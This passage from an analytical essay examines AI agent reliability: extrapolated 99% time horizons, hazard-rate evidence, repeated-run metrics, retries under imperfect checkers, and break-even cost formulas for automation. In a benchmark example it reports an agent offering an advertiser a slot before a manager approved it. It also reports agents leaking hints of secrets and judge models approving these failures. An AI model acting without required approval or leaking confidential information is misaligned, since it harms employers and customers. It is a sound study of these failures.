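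On the logistic curve, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon and 99^(1/β) times the 99% horizon. The second ratio is therefore the first raised to the power ln 99/ln 4, about 3.3, so an error in the 80% horizon produces a much larger error in the 99% horizon. GPT-5.4's published horizons imply a 99% horizon of 45 seconds. If its true 80% horizon were twice the published one, which the alternative fits in the previous section allow, and its 50% horizon were unchanged, its 99% horizon would be ten times as long, or about seven and a half minutes.

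METR's data can't show which curve is right. Ord notes that the logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing the data. In Barry's tests for METR, the Weibull and most of the logistic versions predicted unseen results about equally well. For one-minute tasks, the last two columns of the table imply failure rates of 2.2 and 1.8 percent. An evaluator would need several thousand attempts, spread over many different tasks, to tell those rates apart. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

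Dividing the 50% horizon by 40 gives a rough central estimate of the 95% horizon, and dividing it by 300 gives one for the 99% horizon. Reasonable divisors run from about 13 to 80 for the 95% horizon and from about 70 to 1,200 for the 99% horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes, so its estimated 95% horizon is about 17 minutes, with a range of 8 to 50 minutes. Its estimated 99% horizon is about 2 minutes, with a range of half a minute to 10 minutes.

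### Evidence from individual steps

Researchers who check agents' work step by step have found signs that an agent's hazard rises during a task rather than falls. If it fell, an agent that had got halfway without a mistake would be less likely to make one at the next step than it was at the start. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine language models synthetic tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as updating account balances through a series of operations. In long runs, the models got 58 percent of steps right in the first third and 44 percent in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises as a run goes on.

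This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because a hazard rate measures only first failures. Mittal also found that the models rarely recovered from an error, so one wrong balance early on can make many later steps wrong. If a model had a 5 percent chance of a first error at each step and never recovered, it would get 76 percent of the first ten steps right in a 30-step run but only 27 percent of the last ten, even with a constant hazard rate.

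Mittal's success rates at different task lengths are better evidence. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to inspect each one before it could find the next. Under a constant hazard, doubling the chain's length should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87 percent of 8-step chains, so a constant hazard predicts 76 percent at 16 steps, but it completed only 13 percent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67 percent to 27 percent, compared with a predicted 45 percent. However, the rates move in jumps of about 7 percentage points, which suggests only about 15 attempts at each length, and most of the models date from 2024.

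*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports that reliability falls faster with task duration than independent errors would imply. It attributes this to positive correlation between errors at different steps, but correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly. If two steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, both succeed 81 percent of the time when they are independent and 90 percent of the time when they always succeed or fail together. A faster decline requires steps to be harder, either later in a task or in longer tasks generally.

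Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. Each problem had a short version of 24 steps and a long version of 48 that began with the same 24. In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but in 573 of 800 long ones. Zhao found the same effect in three more experiments, one of them on a second model. On Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to the level of a short task.

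One reason these results are compatible with a falling curve in METR's data is that length is measured in different units. Mittal and Zhao count an agent's steps, while Hamilton's curve uses human minutes, and METR notes that agents often take fewer actions than people. Suppose a task that takes a person four times as long takes an agent only twice as many steps, and doubling the steps multiplies the accumulated hazard by 2.6. The hazard per step then rises, because a constant hazard would only double the total. But quadrupling the human minutes multiplies the accumulated hazard by 2.6 instead of 4, so the hazard per minute falls, with a κ of 0.7. Nobody has shown that steps grow this slowly with human time, so the example establishes only that the two findings need not conflict.

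The design of the tasks also affects how the hazard changes as a task goes on. In a synthetic chain, a single slip usually ruins everything after it, but on a software task an agent can run its code, see an error and repair it. The hardest part of a software task may also come early, when the agent has to find the right approach, and the rest may be more routine. The same agent's hazard could therefore fall during software tasks and rise during arithmetic chains.

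The hazard measured across all tasks can fall even if it doesn't fall within any single task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with one of 8 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. The agent then succeeds on 58 percent of one-hour tasks overall. If the overall hazard were constant, it would succeed on 34 percent of two-hour tasks (58 percent squared), but it actually succeeds on 45 percent because it still completes most of the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Zhao also proves that the same curve could arise with a rising hazard within each task, if tasks differ enough in difficulty.

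Zhao then used METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks to look for a falling hazard within tasks and found no evidence of one. For some leading models the estimates pointed to a rising hazard, but that result disappeared in the newer suite when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task, an assumption that failed in the arithmetic experiments. Hamilton's κ is therefore best read as a description of how success varies across tasks of different lengths. An employer can use it to estimate an agent's chance of success on a new task of known length, but not to judge whether an agent halfway through a task is likely to finish.

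### Why nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon

Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the original time horizon study, estimates in METR's note on its limitations that measuring 99 percent horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A basic statistical calculation gives a similar number. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure (0.99^300 is 0.049), so a perfect score on 300 tasks is just enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that an agent's success rate is above 99 percent. For a 95 percent success rate, the same calculation requires only about 60 tasks.

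METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to about 30 hours. For the agent in the table, plausible 99% horizons run from about 7 seconds to 2 minutes. Covering that range with four bands, each spanning a doubling of length, would require 1,200 tasks, about five times as many as METR has. Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because an agent tends to get the same result on a task each time. The variety Kwa insists on also matters in practice, because a narrow set of tasks might leave out the kind of job the agent would fail in use.

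The tasks must also be almost free of faults, with well under 1 percent broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If a design mistake made 2 percent of the tasks in every band impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98 percent at any task length, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. So would every other agent's, so the measure would not separate a perfect agent from a mediocre one.

The next table shows how impossible tasks would change the measured horizons of the agent with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.815. Each horizon comes from dividing the required success rate by the share of sound tasks, then putting the result into the logistic formula.

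| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 min | 25 min | 3 min 42 s | 29 s |
| 0.5% | 135 min | 24 min | 3 min 15 s | 12 s |
| 1% | 134 min | 23 min | 2 min 49 s | zero |
| 2% | 130 min | 22 min | 1 min 58 s | zero |

If 2 percent of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by 5 percent and the 95% horizon by nearly half. In a suite the size of METR's, 2 percent is only four or five tasks, and METR has already had to remove flawed ones. Scoring errors can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If a scoring program wrongly accepts half of an agent's failures, a true success rate of 98 percent appears to be 99 percent.

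METR's usual method would hide the problem, because a logistic curve reaches 99 percent success at some task length whatever the data. The broken tasks would make the fitted curve shallower, and the formula would still give a 99 percent horizon, but a much shorter one. Readers should check whether a published 99 percent horizon comes from tasks of that length or from a curve fitted mostly to longer tasks.

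### Whether horizons at higher success rates keep pace

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, give or take about 40, and the 80% horizon doubled every 213. If the pattern holds at 99%, the 99% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon but doubles just as often.

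Extending METR's published figures to 99 percent doesn't clearly show whether the 99% horizon is growing as fast as the horizons at lower success rates. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, on the larger suite and with the original fitting method, the 50% horizon grew 6.6-fold and the 80% horizon 5.5-fold. The logistic formula puts the 99% horizon at 9.5 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35 seconds for GPT-5.2, only a 3.6-fold increase. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than 14-fold, while the 99% horizon fell to 8.7 seconds. As the previous section explained, a few failures on easy tasks distort the slope for Opus 4.6, and the formula magnifies that distortion. Giving every model the same slope removes the distortion, but it also makes all horizons grow at the same rate by construction, so it can't test whether their growth rates differ.

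Hamilton's results support METR's expectation somewhat better. According to Ord, κ changed little as models improved over the years, while the hazard fell at every point in a task. If κ is constant, the success curve keeps its shape and stretches towards longer tasks, so the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor. This factor equals the reduction in the hazard rate only if the hazard is constant throughout a task, although the longer version of Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) says they are equal whatever the curve's shape. With a κ of 0.7, for example, halving the hazard at every point makes every horizon about 2.7 times as long.

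However, the curve can't simply stretch if agents have a minimum failure rate that task length doesn't affect. Barry caps success rates at 99.5 percent, inspired by research suggesting that people fail 0.5 to 1 percent of trivial tasks. Suppose an agent fails 1.5 percent of even the easiest tasks, perhaps because it occasionally misreads an instruction. Its true 99% horizon is zero, however long its 50% horizon becomes. Once developers bring that failure rate below 1 percent, the 99% horizon rises above zero. This growth would look like a sudden jump, with no steady doubling time.

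On the logistic curve, the 95% horizon is about 7 minutes for GPT-5.4 and 18 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in reliability could lengthen the 95% horizon several times over. Growth would slow again once the horizon passed half an hour. METR's expectation is a sensible default over many years, but over the next year or two the 95% horizon could easily grow faster than the 50% horizon without agents becoming much more dependable.

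## Finding out whether failures repeat and whether retries help

An agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might solve half of them every time and always fail the rest. The success curve is the same in both cases, but an employer should respond differently. If the failures are random, trying again will often work, provided someone can tell a good result from a bad one. If the same tasks fail every time, retries are useless, but the employer can learn which tasks those are and give them to people.

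GPT-5 fell between these extremes. METR found that, of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours (close to GPT-5's original 50% horizon), the model solved about a third in every run, a third in no run, and a third in only some runs. METR makes only six runs per task, so passing every run doesn't prove that the model would always solve the task. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would pass all six runs about half the time.

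### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures separate random failures from repeated ones. Success at least once in k runs, written pass@k, is the share of tasks an agent solves in one or more of k attempts. Success every time in k runs, written pass^k, is the share it solves in all of them. If the agent has the same chance p on every task, and one run's result has no bearing on the next, then

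success at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time = p^k

If an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each task on every run, and the runs are independent, then over three runs it solves on average 87.5 percent of tasks at least once and 12.5 percent every time. When the chance of success differs between tasks, the same calculation applies to each task separately, and the overall rates are the averages across tasks.

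Suppose each run has a 50 percent chance of solving any given task in the middle third of METR's split. With three runs per task, the agent would solve at least once all of the first third, 87.5 percent of the middle third and none of the last, or 62.5 percent of all tasks. It would succeed on all three runs for the whole first third and 12.5 percent of the middle third, or 37.5 percent of all tasks.

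| Runs | At least once, even odds on every task | Every time, even odds on every task | At least once, METR's split | Every time, METR's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 66.1% | 33.9% |

Assuming that the agent has even odds on each task in the middle third is generous about how much retries help. If its chances on those tasks were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, three runs would solve only 58.3 percent of all tasks at least once, but 41.7 percent every time.

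Retries lose value quickly under METR's split because each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task at all. The next attempt has a 17 percent chance of success after one failure, 10 percent after two, and 6 percent after three. If the agent has done a task correctly once, it has an 83 percent chance of doing it correctly again, so an employer can learn a good deal about recurring work from a trial run.

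### Measuring the split

An employer can find out whether an agent's failures repeat by running it several times on each task in a sample of the employer's own work. Three runs per task is the bare minimum. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on a task has a 25 percent chance of getting the same result all three times, which would make the task look like one it always passes or always fails. With six runs, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

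Cubing an agent's measured success rate on each task to estimate its chance of passing three times in a row gives too high a figure when averaged over many tasks. If an agent passes three of its six runs at a task, for example, cubing gives 12.5 percent. The standard estimate instead counts every possible group of three runs. Only one of the 20 groups is all successes, so the estimate is 5 percent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also recommends separating the variation between runs of one task from the differences between tasks, and reporting the uncertainty of the final figure. More runs help measure the variation within a task, but only more tasks show how the agent will do on work it hasn't yet seen.

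*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of this kind that ran Anthropic's Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. Sonnet passed 19 percent of the runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those every time. With a 19 percent chance on every task, it would have passed about 57 tasks at least once and almost certainly none all five times. Differences between tasks accounted for 78 percent of the variation in its scores, and chance differences between runs accounted for the rest. The amount of randomness was hard to measure. Sonnet's scores varied between runs on 25 percent of the 87 tasks, but when the researchers repeated the test on 50 of them with the same settings, scores varied on 46 percent.

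### A workday repeated three times

Office work shows a similar mixture. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a job in a simulated organisation for one working day. The 100 tasks cover 60 occupations. Work arrives by email, chat and calendar, and language models play the 482 coworkers, who have their own goals and authority. The work is technically easy, but it is hard to know whose approval the agent needs, what it may tell a customer and when to wait for someone else. Each task has several checks, 566 in all, each for one thing the agent must or must not do. A run passes only if another language model judges that it meets every check.

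The best agent was Astra 6.2, a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting. It passed 68.2 percent of tasks on a single run. In three runs, it passed 84.0 percent at least once and 50.0 percent every time. If it had had the same chance on every task, it would have passed 97 percent at least once and 32 percent every time. A second run passed more than a third of the tasks that failed the first, and a third run passed about a fifth of those that remained.

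The table shows other models at their highest settings.

| Model | Single run | At least once in three | Every time in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 32.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's results are close to the 62.5 and 37.5 percent calculated from METR's split, though the work is quite different. Opus 5.5 is only three points behind it on a single run, but its failures are much more random. An employer who could check every result and retry would do better with Opus 5.5, while one who had to accept the first result every day would do better with GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from only 100 tasks, so they are uncertain by about 10 points either way.

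In one task, the agent is a television programming director whose schedule changes when a network broadcast displaces a local show. Astra 6.2 updated the listings and informed the other departments in all three runs. In two of them, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

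Many of the other failures were similar. The three strongest configurations failed 305 runs on tasks with both technical and organisational checks, and in 79 percent of those runs they passed every technical check. Barres and colleagues sort failures into work left undone, overstepping, and leaking private information. On checks of discretion, agents most often failed by refusing to share a secret but hinting at what it was. More reasoning cut failures to do something required by 30 percent, but cut failures to hold back by only 10 percent.

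These rates shouldn't be taken as the failure rates of ordinary office work. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, which lowers the scores. The judge raised the scores by passing some runs that should have failed. In an earlier set of runs, human reviewers failed 8 of the 73 that the judge had passed. The tasks are also hard for any newcomer. Professionals working alone passed every check on only 6 percent of their workdays, although they had to learn an unfamiliar company while the clock ran at eight times normal speed.

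Giving the second attempt to a different model made no significant difference here. One run each of the two best models solved 79.5 percent of tasks at least once, compared with 79.9 percent for two runs of Astra 6.2, the stronger of the two. Models find different tasks hard, which favors switching, but the other model was weaker overall, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with average success

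Repeatability is one part of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with faulty tools or a reworded request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how much harm its failures do.

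Twelve metrics cover the four dimensions. Outcome consistency, the metric closest to this section's question, is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. A task that the agent always solves or never solves scores 1, one it solves in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one it solves half the time scores 0. METR's split would score 0.67. An agent that failed every run of every task would also score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside a success rate.

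The paper first appeared in February 2026 with 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice wherever they could. Results still varied, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the course of a long run.

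Average success rose steadily over those 24 months, but reliability rose much less, improving moderately on customer service and barely at all on the research tasks. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same project, describes the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time as substantial for every model.

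Even so, agents can now do more work dependably. The reliability score leaves out average success by design, so an agent can solve far more tasks every time without scoring much higher. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5, also came out before the large gains of autumn 2026. On Barres and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5, released in April, solved 10 percent every time, while Astra 6.2, released in November, solved 50 percent. Of the tasks that each model solved at least once, GPT-5.5 solved 31 percent every time and Astra 6.2 solved 60 percent. Progress was uneven, though, as Opus 5.5, released in September, reached only 34 percent on that second measure.

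The pattern of an agent's failures wouldn't matter if the agent were capable enough to hardly ever fail, which is one objection to measuring reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but note that current agents are far from perfect. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the pattern stops mattering at 99.9 to 99.999 percent success for high-stakes work without supervision. They concede that extending their trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

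### Retries need a way to recognise success

The figures for success at least once assume that someone can pick out the successful run. In practice a person or a program has to check each result, and a checker that sometimes approves failures limits what retries can achieve. Suppose it approves every correct result but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker approves something. On a task where each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the approved result is correct is

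p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If an agent succeeds half the time and the checker approves every success and one failure in ten, 91 percent of approved results are correct. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that share. For a task the agent solves one time in five, the share is 71 percent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) demonstrates this limit on programming tasks and shows that it applies in any field where the checker sometimes approves failures.

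Repeated failures make the problem worse because each retry of a task the agent can never do is another chance for a wrong result to get through. The next table applies the same checker to METR's split, again with even odds on the middle third. Missed errors are wrong results that the checker approves and nobody else catches.

| Attempts allowed | Correct results | Missed errors | Nothing approved | Share of approved work that is wrong |
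|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 45.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 11.8% | 27.3% | 16% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 24.7% | 11.6% | 28% |

Allowing ten attempts instead of three adds fewer than three correct results per hundred tasks, but about thirteen errors that the checker misses. With a checker like this, an employer should allow one or two retries and then pass the task to a person.

Software has better automatic checks than most work, but they are imperfect. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, found that unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected answer, can approve wrong code and reject correct code. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, so an employer who upgrades an agent should measure the checker's error rate again. Adding more language models as judges can make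 wrong approvals more likely if the judges miss the same errors.

Barres and colleagues show how serious those blind spots can be. They asked five models to read 446 of the simulated workdays, without the list of checks, and decide whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the failed runs. Claude Fable 5.2 approved 97 percent of the runs that passed the checks and 78 percent of those that failed. If it approved Astra 6.2's runs at those rates, 73 percent of the approved runs would be correct, only slightly better than the 68 percent without a checker. Every time the judges read the two days with the unauthorised advertising offer, they approved them.

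Asking the agent how confident it is works no better. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, most models' stated confidence did not distinguish their successes from their failures. Trusting two runs when they agree is also risky. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study by the data company Toloka, looked at tasks that GPT and Claude models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. In about 74 percent of cases, every failing run made the same mistake, so two wrong runs would appear to confirm each other.

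A retry also doesn't help if the first attempt has already caused harm. The programming director's offer reached the advertiser before anyone could check it. For work like this, the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts matters only if the employer holds the agent's messages as drafts until they pass a check.

### Splitting a task into checked steps

On a long job, an employer can check each step as the agent finishes it and redo only the steps that fail. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a constant hazard rate takes on an eight-hour job. It has a 25% chance of completing the whole job. Splitting the job into eight one-hour steps, each with an 84% chance of success, doesn't change that by itself. But if the employer checks each step perfectly and allows up to three attempts per step, the chance of completing all eight rises to 97%. Allowing up to three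 attempts at the whole job, with a perfect check at the end of each, would raise it to only 58%.

Starting afresh at every step does more harm if the hazard rate falls during a task, because the agent keeps returning to the start, where the risk of failure is highest. The table compares a constant hazard rate with a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7.

| Method | Constant hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
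| Whole job, one attempt | 25% | 32% |
| Eight steps, one attempt each | 25% | 12% |
| Whole job, up to three attempts, perfect checker | 58% | 69% |
| Eight steps, up to three attempts each, perfect checker | 97% | 91% |
| Whole job, up to three attempts, checker approves one failure in five | 49% | 59% |
| Eight steps, up to three attempts each, checker approves one failure in five | 73% | 60% |

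If the hazard falls as the job goes on, splitting the job into eight steps without checks cuts the success rate from 32 to 12 percent. Perfect checks more than make up for this, but if the checker approves one failure in five, the eight steps do no better than three attempts at the whole job.

The falling-hazard column may understate how well fresh starts work. As the previous section explained, the hazard can fall across a collection of tasks without falling within any one of them, and the model did better on Zhao's arithmetic chains when it began the second half as a new task. How much an agent loses by starting fresh probably depends on what it has learned so far. An agent that has spent an hour learning its way around an unfamiliar program loses that knowledge if it starts again without notes.

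All these figures also depend on failures being random. If the agent could never do 2 percent of the steps, its success rate would fall from 97 percent to 82 percent, because a single impossible step stops the whole job.

Redoing sound work can also add errors. In an experiment from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), the model CodeLlama wrote test cases while a trained checker evaluated its unfinished output. Having the model back up and rewrite when the checker rejected its output gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than having it write several versions of each line and keep the best. But allowing more backtracking sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because rewriting gave the model new chances to make mistakes.

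Some jobs can't be split this way. For instance, nobody can list the steps of a long debugging job in advance, and a repair that passes its own check may turn out to be wrong when later faults are found. Even when the steps are clear, the results may all pass their checks and still not fit together. If that happens on one job in ten, checking the steps can't raise the success rate above 90 percent, and the employer still needs to check the finished work.

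## Calculating the reliability at which automation pays

Break-even reliability is the success rate above which using an agent costs less than having a person do the task. It depends on what the work costs, how well someone can check it, and the consequences of missing a bad result. An agent can therefore be reliable enough for one task and far too unreliable for another of the same length.

### The cost comparison

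Besides the agent's success rate, p, the comparison needs six quantities, each measured per task:

- H, the cost of having a person do the task
- a, the cost of one attempt by the agent
- r, the cost of review
- d, the share of the agent's failures that review catches
- L, the loss from a missed error, including the cost of putting it right
- e, the share of tasks on which a person makes an error of the same kind

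If a person does the task, the employer pays H every time and loses L on a share e of tasks. The average cost is

H + eL

If the agent does the task, the employer pays a + r every time. The agent fails on a share 1 − p of tasks. Review catches a share d of those failures, and a person redoes them at a cost of H each. The calculation assumes that the redone work is correct. The other failures are missed errors, which cost L each. The average cost is

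a + r + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L)

Break-even reliability, p*, is the success rate at which the two costs are equal. Solving for it gives

p* = 1 − (H + eL − a − r) / (dH + (1 − d)L)

The top of the fraction is what the employer saves when the agent succeeds, and the bottom is the average cost of a failure. If a failure costs ten times what a success saves, the employer can afford one failure in ten tasks. If the agent and the review cost more than a person's work and errors, p* is above 100 percent, so no agent is reliable enough.

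### A two-hour task

Suppose a two-hour task costs $120 when a person does it and $5 when an agent attempts it, and that people never make errors. If a $20 review catches every agent failure, a success saves $95, and a failure costs $120 more than a success because a person must then do the task. The break-even success rate, p*, is therefore 1 − 95/120, or about 21 percent. An agent that fails three times in four would still save a little money on average, because each failure wastes only the $25 spent on the attempt and the review.

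Without review, a success saves $115. If a missed error costs $5,000, the break-even success rate p* is 1 − 115/5,000, or 97.7 percent. A $20 review reduces the saving to $95. If it catches 90 percent of failures, the average failure costs 0.9 × $120 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $608, of which $500 comes from missed errors, and p* falls to 1 − 95/608, or 84 percent.

People make errors too, which lowers the reliability an agent needs. If they get 2 percent of tasks wrong, each task costs $120 in pay plus $100 in expected losses, or $220 in total. Break-even reliability then falls to about 96 percent without review and 68 percent with the imperfect review.

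The 68 percent is slightly too low, because the formula assumes that the same people make no errors when they redo a task. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use almost the same cost comparison but assume that redone work fails as often as other human work. This changes dH in the formula to d(H + eL). The table shows the effect when a missed error costs $5,000.

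| Review | People never err | People err on 2% of tasks, but never when redoing one | People err on 2% of tasks, including redone ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, $20 | 21% | below zero | 11% |
| Catches 90%, $20 | 84% | 68% | 72% |
| None | 97.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |

The entry below zero would mean that an agent was worth using even if it always failed. The simple formula gives this result because every task would then end with a flawless redo, which is better than the person's ordinary work. The formula is therefore unreliable when review is very good and human errors are expensive.

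Employers often check people's work too. If reviewing a person's work also costs $20, the review costs cancel out, and p* with perfect review and no human errors falls from 21 percent to 4 percent.

The assumed $5 cost of the agent's attempt has little effect on p* unless the true cost is much higher. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost for each hour the work would take a human. It puts GPT-5 at about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer. At $13 an hour, the two-hour task would cost $26 per attempt, and p* with perfect review would be 38 percent. At $120 an hour, an attempt would cost $240, twice as much as the person in this example, so using the agent would never save money.

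Ord cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. The method probably also overstates the cost of a typical task, because a budget that reaches a two-hour horizon also has to cover successes on much longer tasks. Still, an employer should use the agent's actual bill for tasks of the relevant length, since the cost per hour may change as tasks get longer.

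### How much review to buy

An employer who can buy the $20 review doesn't have to wait for an agent that succeeds 97.7 percent of the time. Each failure that review catches costs H instead of L, so review is worth its price as long as

r < (1 − p) × d × (L − H)

In the example without human error, reviewing the agent's work is cheaper than skipping review until the agent fails on fewer than about 0.46 percent of tasks. The cheapest choice is therefore a person when the agent's success rate is below 84 percent, an agent with review from 84 to 99.5 percent, and an agent without review above that.

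Huang and colleagues show that such switches are abrupt. For tasks of one kind, cost changes linearly with the share the employer hands to the agent, so the best choice is to hand over either none or all of them. A small improvement in the agent, or a small difference in how well someone checks its work, can therefore change the best choice from one to the other.

The person who decides whether to check the agent's work may also face different costs from the employer. Suppose a worker bears the full cost of checking and redoing work, but only $500 of each $5,000 loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus. With an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time, an unchecked task costs the worker $30 and a checked one about $33, so the worker stops checking. This raises the employer's full cost from about $55 a task to $255, more than twice the cost of having a person do it. Huang and colleagues point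 out that this can happen even if the worker is not lazy and does not trust the agent too much.

A longer review costs more but also catches more failures. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a rule from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which the chance of missing something falls exponentially with the time spent looking. If 20 minutes of review at $1 a minute catches 90 percent of failures, then 40 minutes catches 99 percent. The longer review costs twice as much but lowers p* from 84 percent to 56 percent. p* is lowest, at 52 percent, when the review lasts about 49 minutes.

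This large gain depends on the reviewer being able to find every failure given enough time. If 5 percent of failures look right no matter how long the reviewer spends, p* with the 40-minute review is 82 percent instead of 56 percent. When errors are expensive, it is therefore worth finding out whether reviewers miss failures because they run out of time or because the output contains no sign of them.

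In Lijo's model, an employer who chooses the amount of review that minimizes cost spends less time on review as agents improve, because better agents need less checking. The share of tasks with a missed error stays the same until the agent is good enough to use without review, so customers may see no fewer errors even after the agent has improved a great deal.

### When a task needs 98 percent

In the note on METR's website, Kwa applies the 98 percent requirement only to critical work that is hard to verify, which means a large L and a small d in the formula. The human error rate must also be low for the requirement to be that high.

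The table shows how large the loss from a missed error must be before the two-hour task needs 98 percent reliability. Each review costs $20, and the redone work is correct.

| Review | People never err | People err on 0.5% | People err on 1% | People err on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,750 | $7,667 | $11,500 | never |
| Catches half | $9,380 | $18,760 | never | never |
| Catches 90% | $46,420 | never | never | never |

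If nobody reviews the work and people make no errors, the loss has to be about 48 times what the person costs. A loss that large is quite possible for a two-hour job such as preparing a large payment or changing a live database. But if people get 2 percent of such jobs wrong, no loss is large enough, because raising L also makes their errors more expensive. As L grows, p* approaches 1 − e/(1 − d), which equals the human success rate when there is no review.

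The second row has another "never" because the employer reviews the agent's work but not the person's. If an agent fails on 2 percent of tasks and review catches half its failures, errors get through on 1 percent of tasks, the same rate as for a person who errs on 1 percent. This advantage mostly disappears if the employer reviews people's work equally carefully.

Kwa's claim is therefore right for a fairly specific kind of work, which people do almost perfectly, where an error costs many times the price of the work and review is weak. Review is also useless when the agent's action takes effect immediately and nobody can reverse it, even if the mistake is obvious afterwards.

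Such work is often short. With a fixed loss of $5,000, no review and no human error, a six-minute task that costs $6 by hand and 25 cents by agent needs 99.9 percent reliability. A 40-hour task that costs $2,400 by hand and $100 by agent needs only 54 percent, because each success saves more. Agents are most reliable on short tasks, but on those tasks a single expensive error can cancel the savings from hundreds of successes. If the loss grows in proportion to the cost of the work, as it might when a failed project has to start again, p* doesn't change with task length.

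The loss from a missed error is often the hardest quantity to estimate. An employer who knows the agent's success rate can instead calculate the loss at which automation stops paying. With a 90 percent success rate and the $20 review that catches 90 percent of failures, that loss is $8,420. The employer then only has to judge whether a missed error would cost more or less than that.

Lijo applies this method to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be too hard for it. Consultants given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes on average and got 60 percent of answers right, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5 percent for consultants without GPT-4. GPT-4 was worth using only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is just 9 minutes longer than doing the whole task by hand.

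### When another attempt pays

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, and one attempt plus a perfect review costs $25. If a person does the task for $120 whenever the agent fails, the average cost is $25 + 0.5 × $120 = $85.

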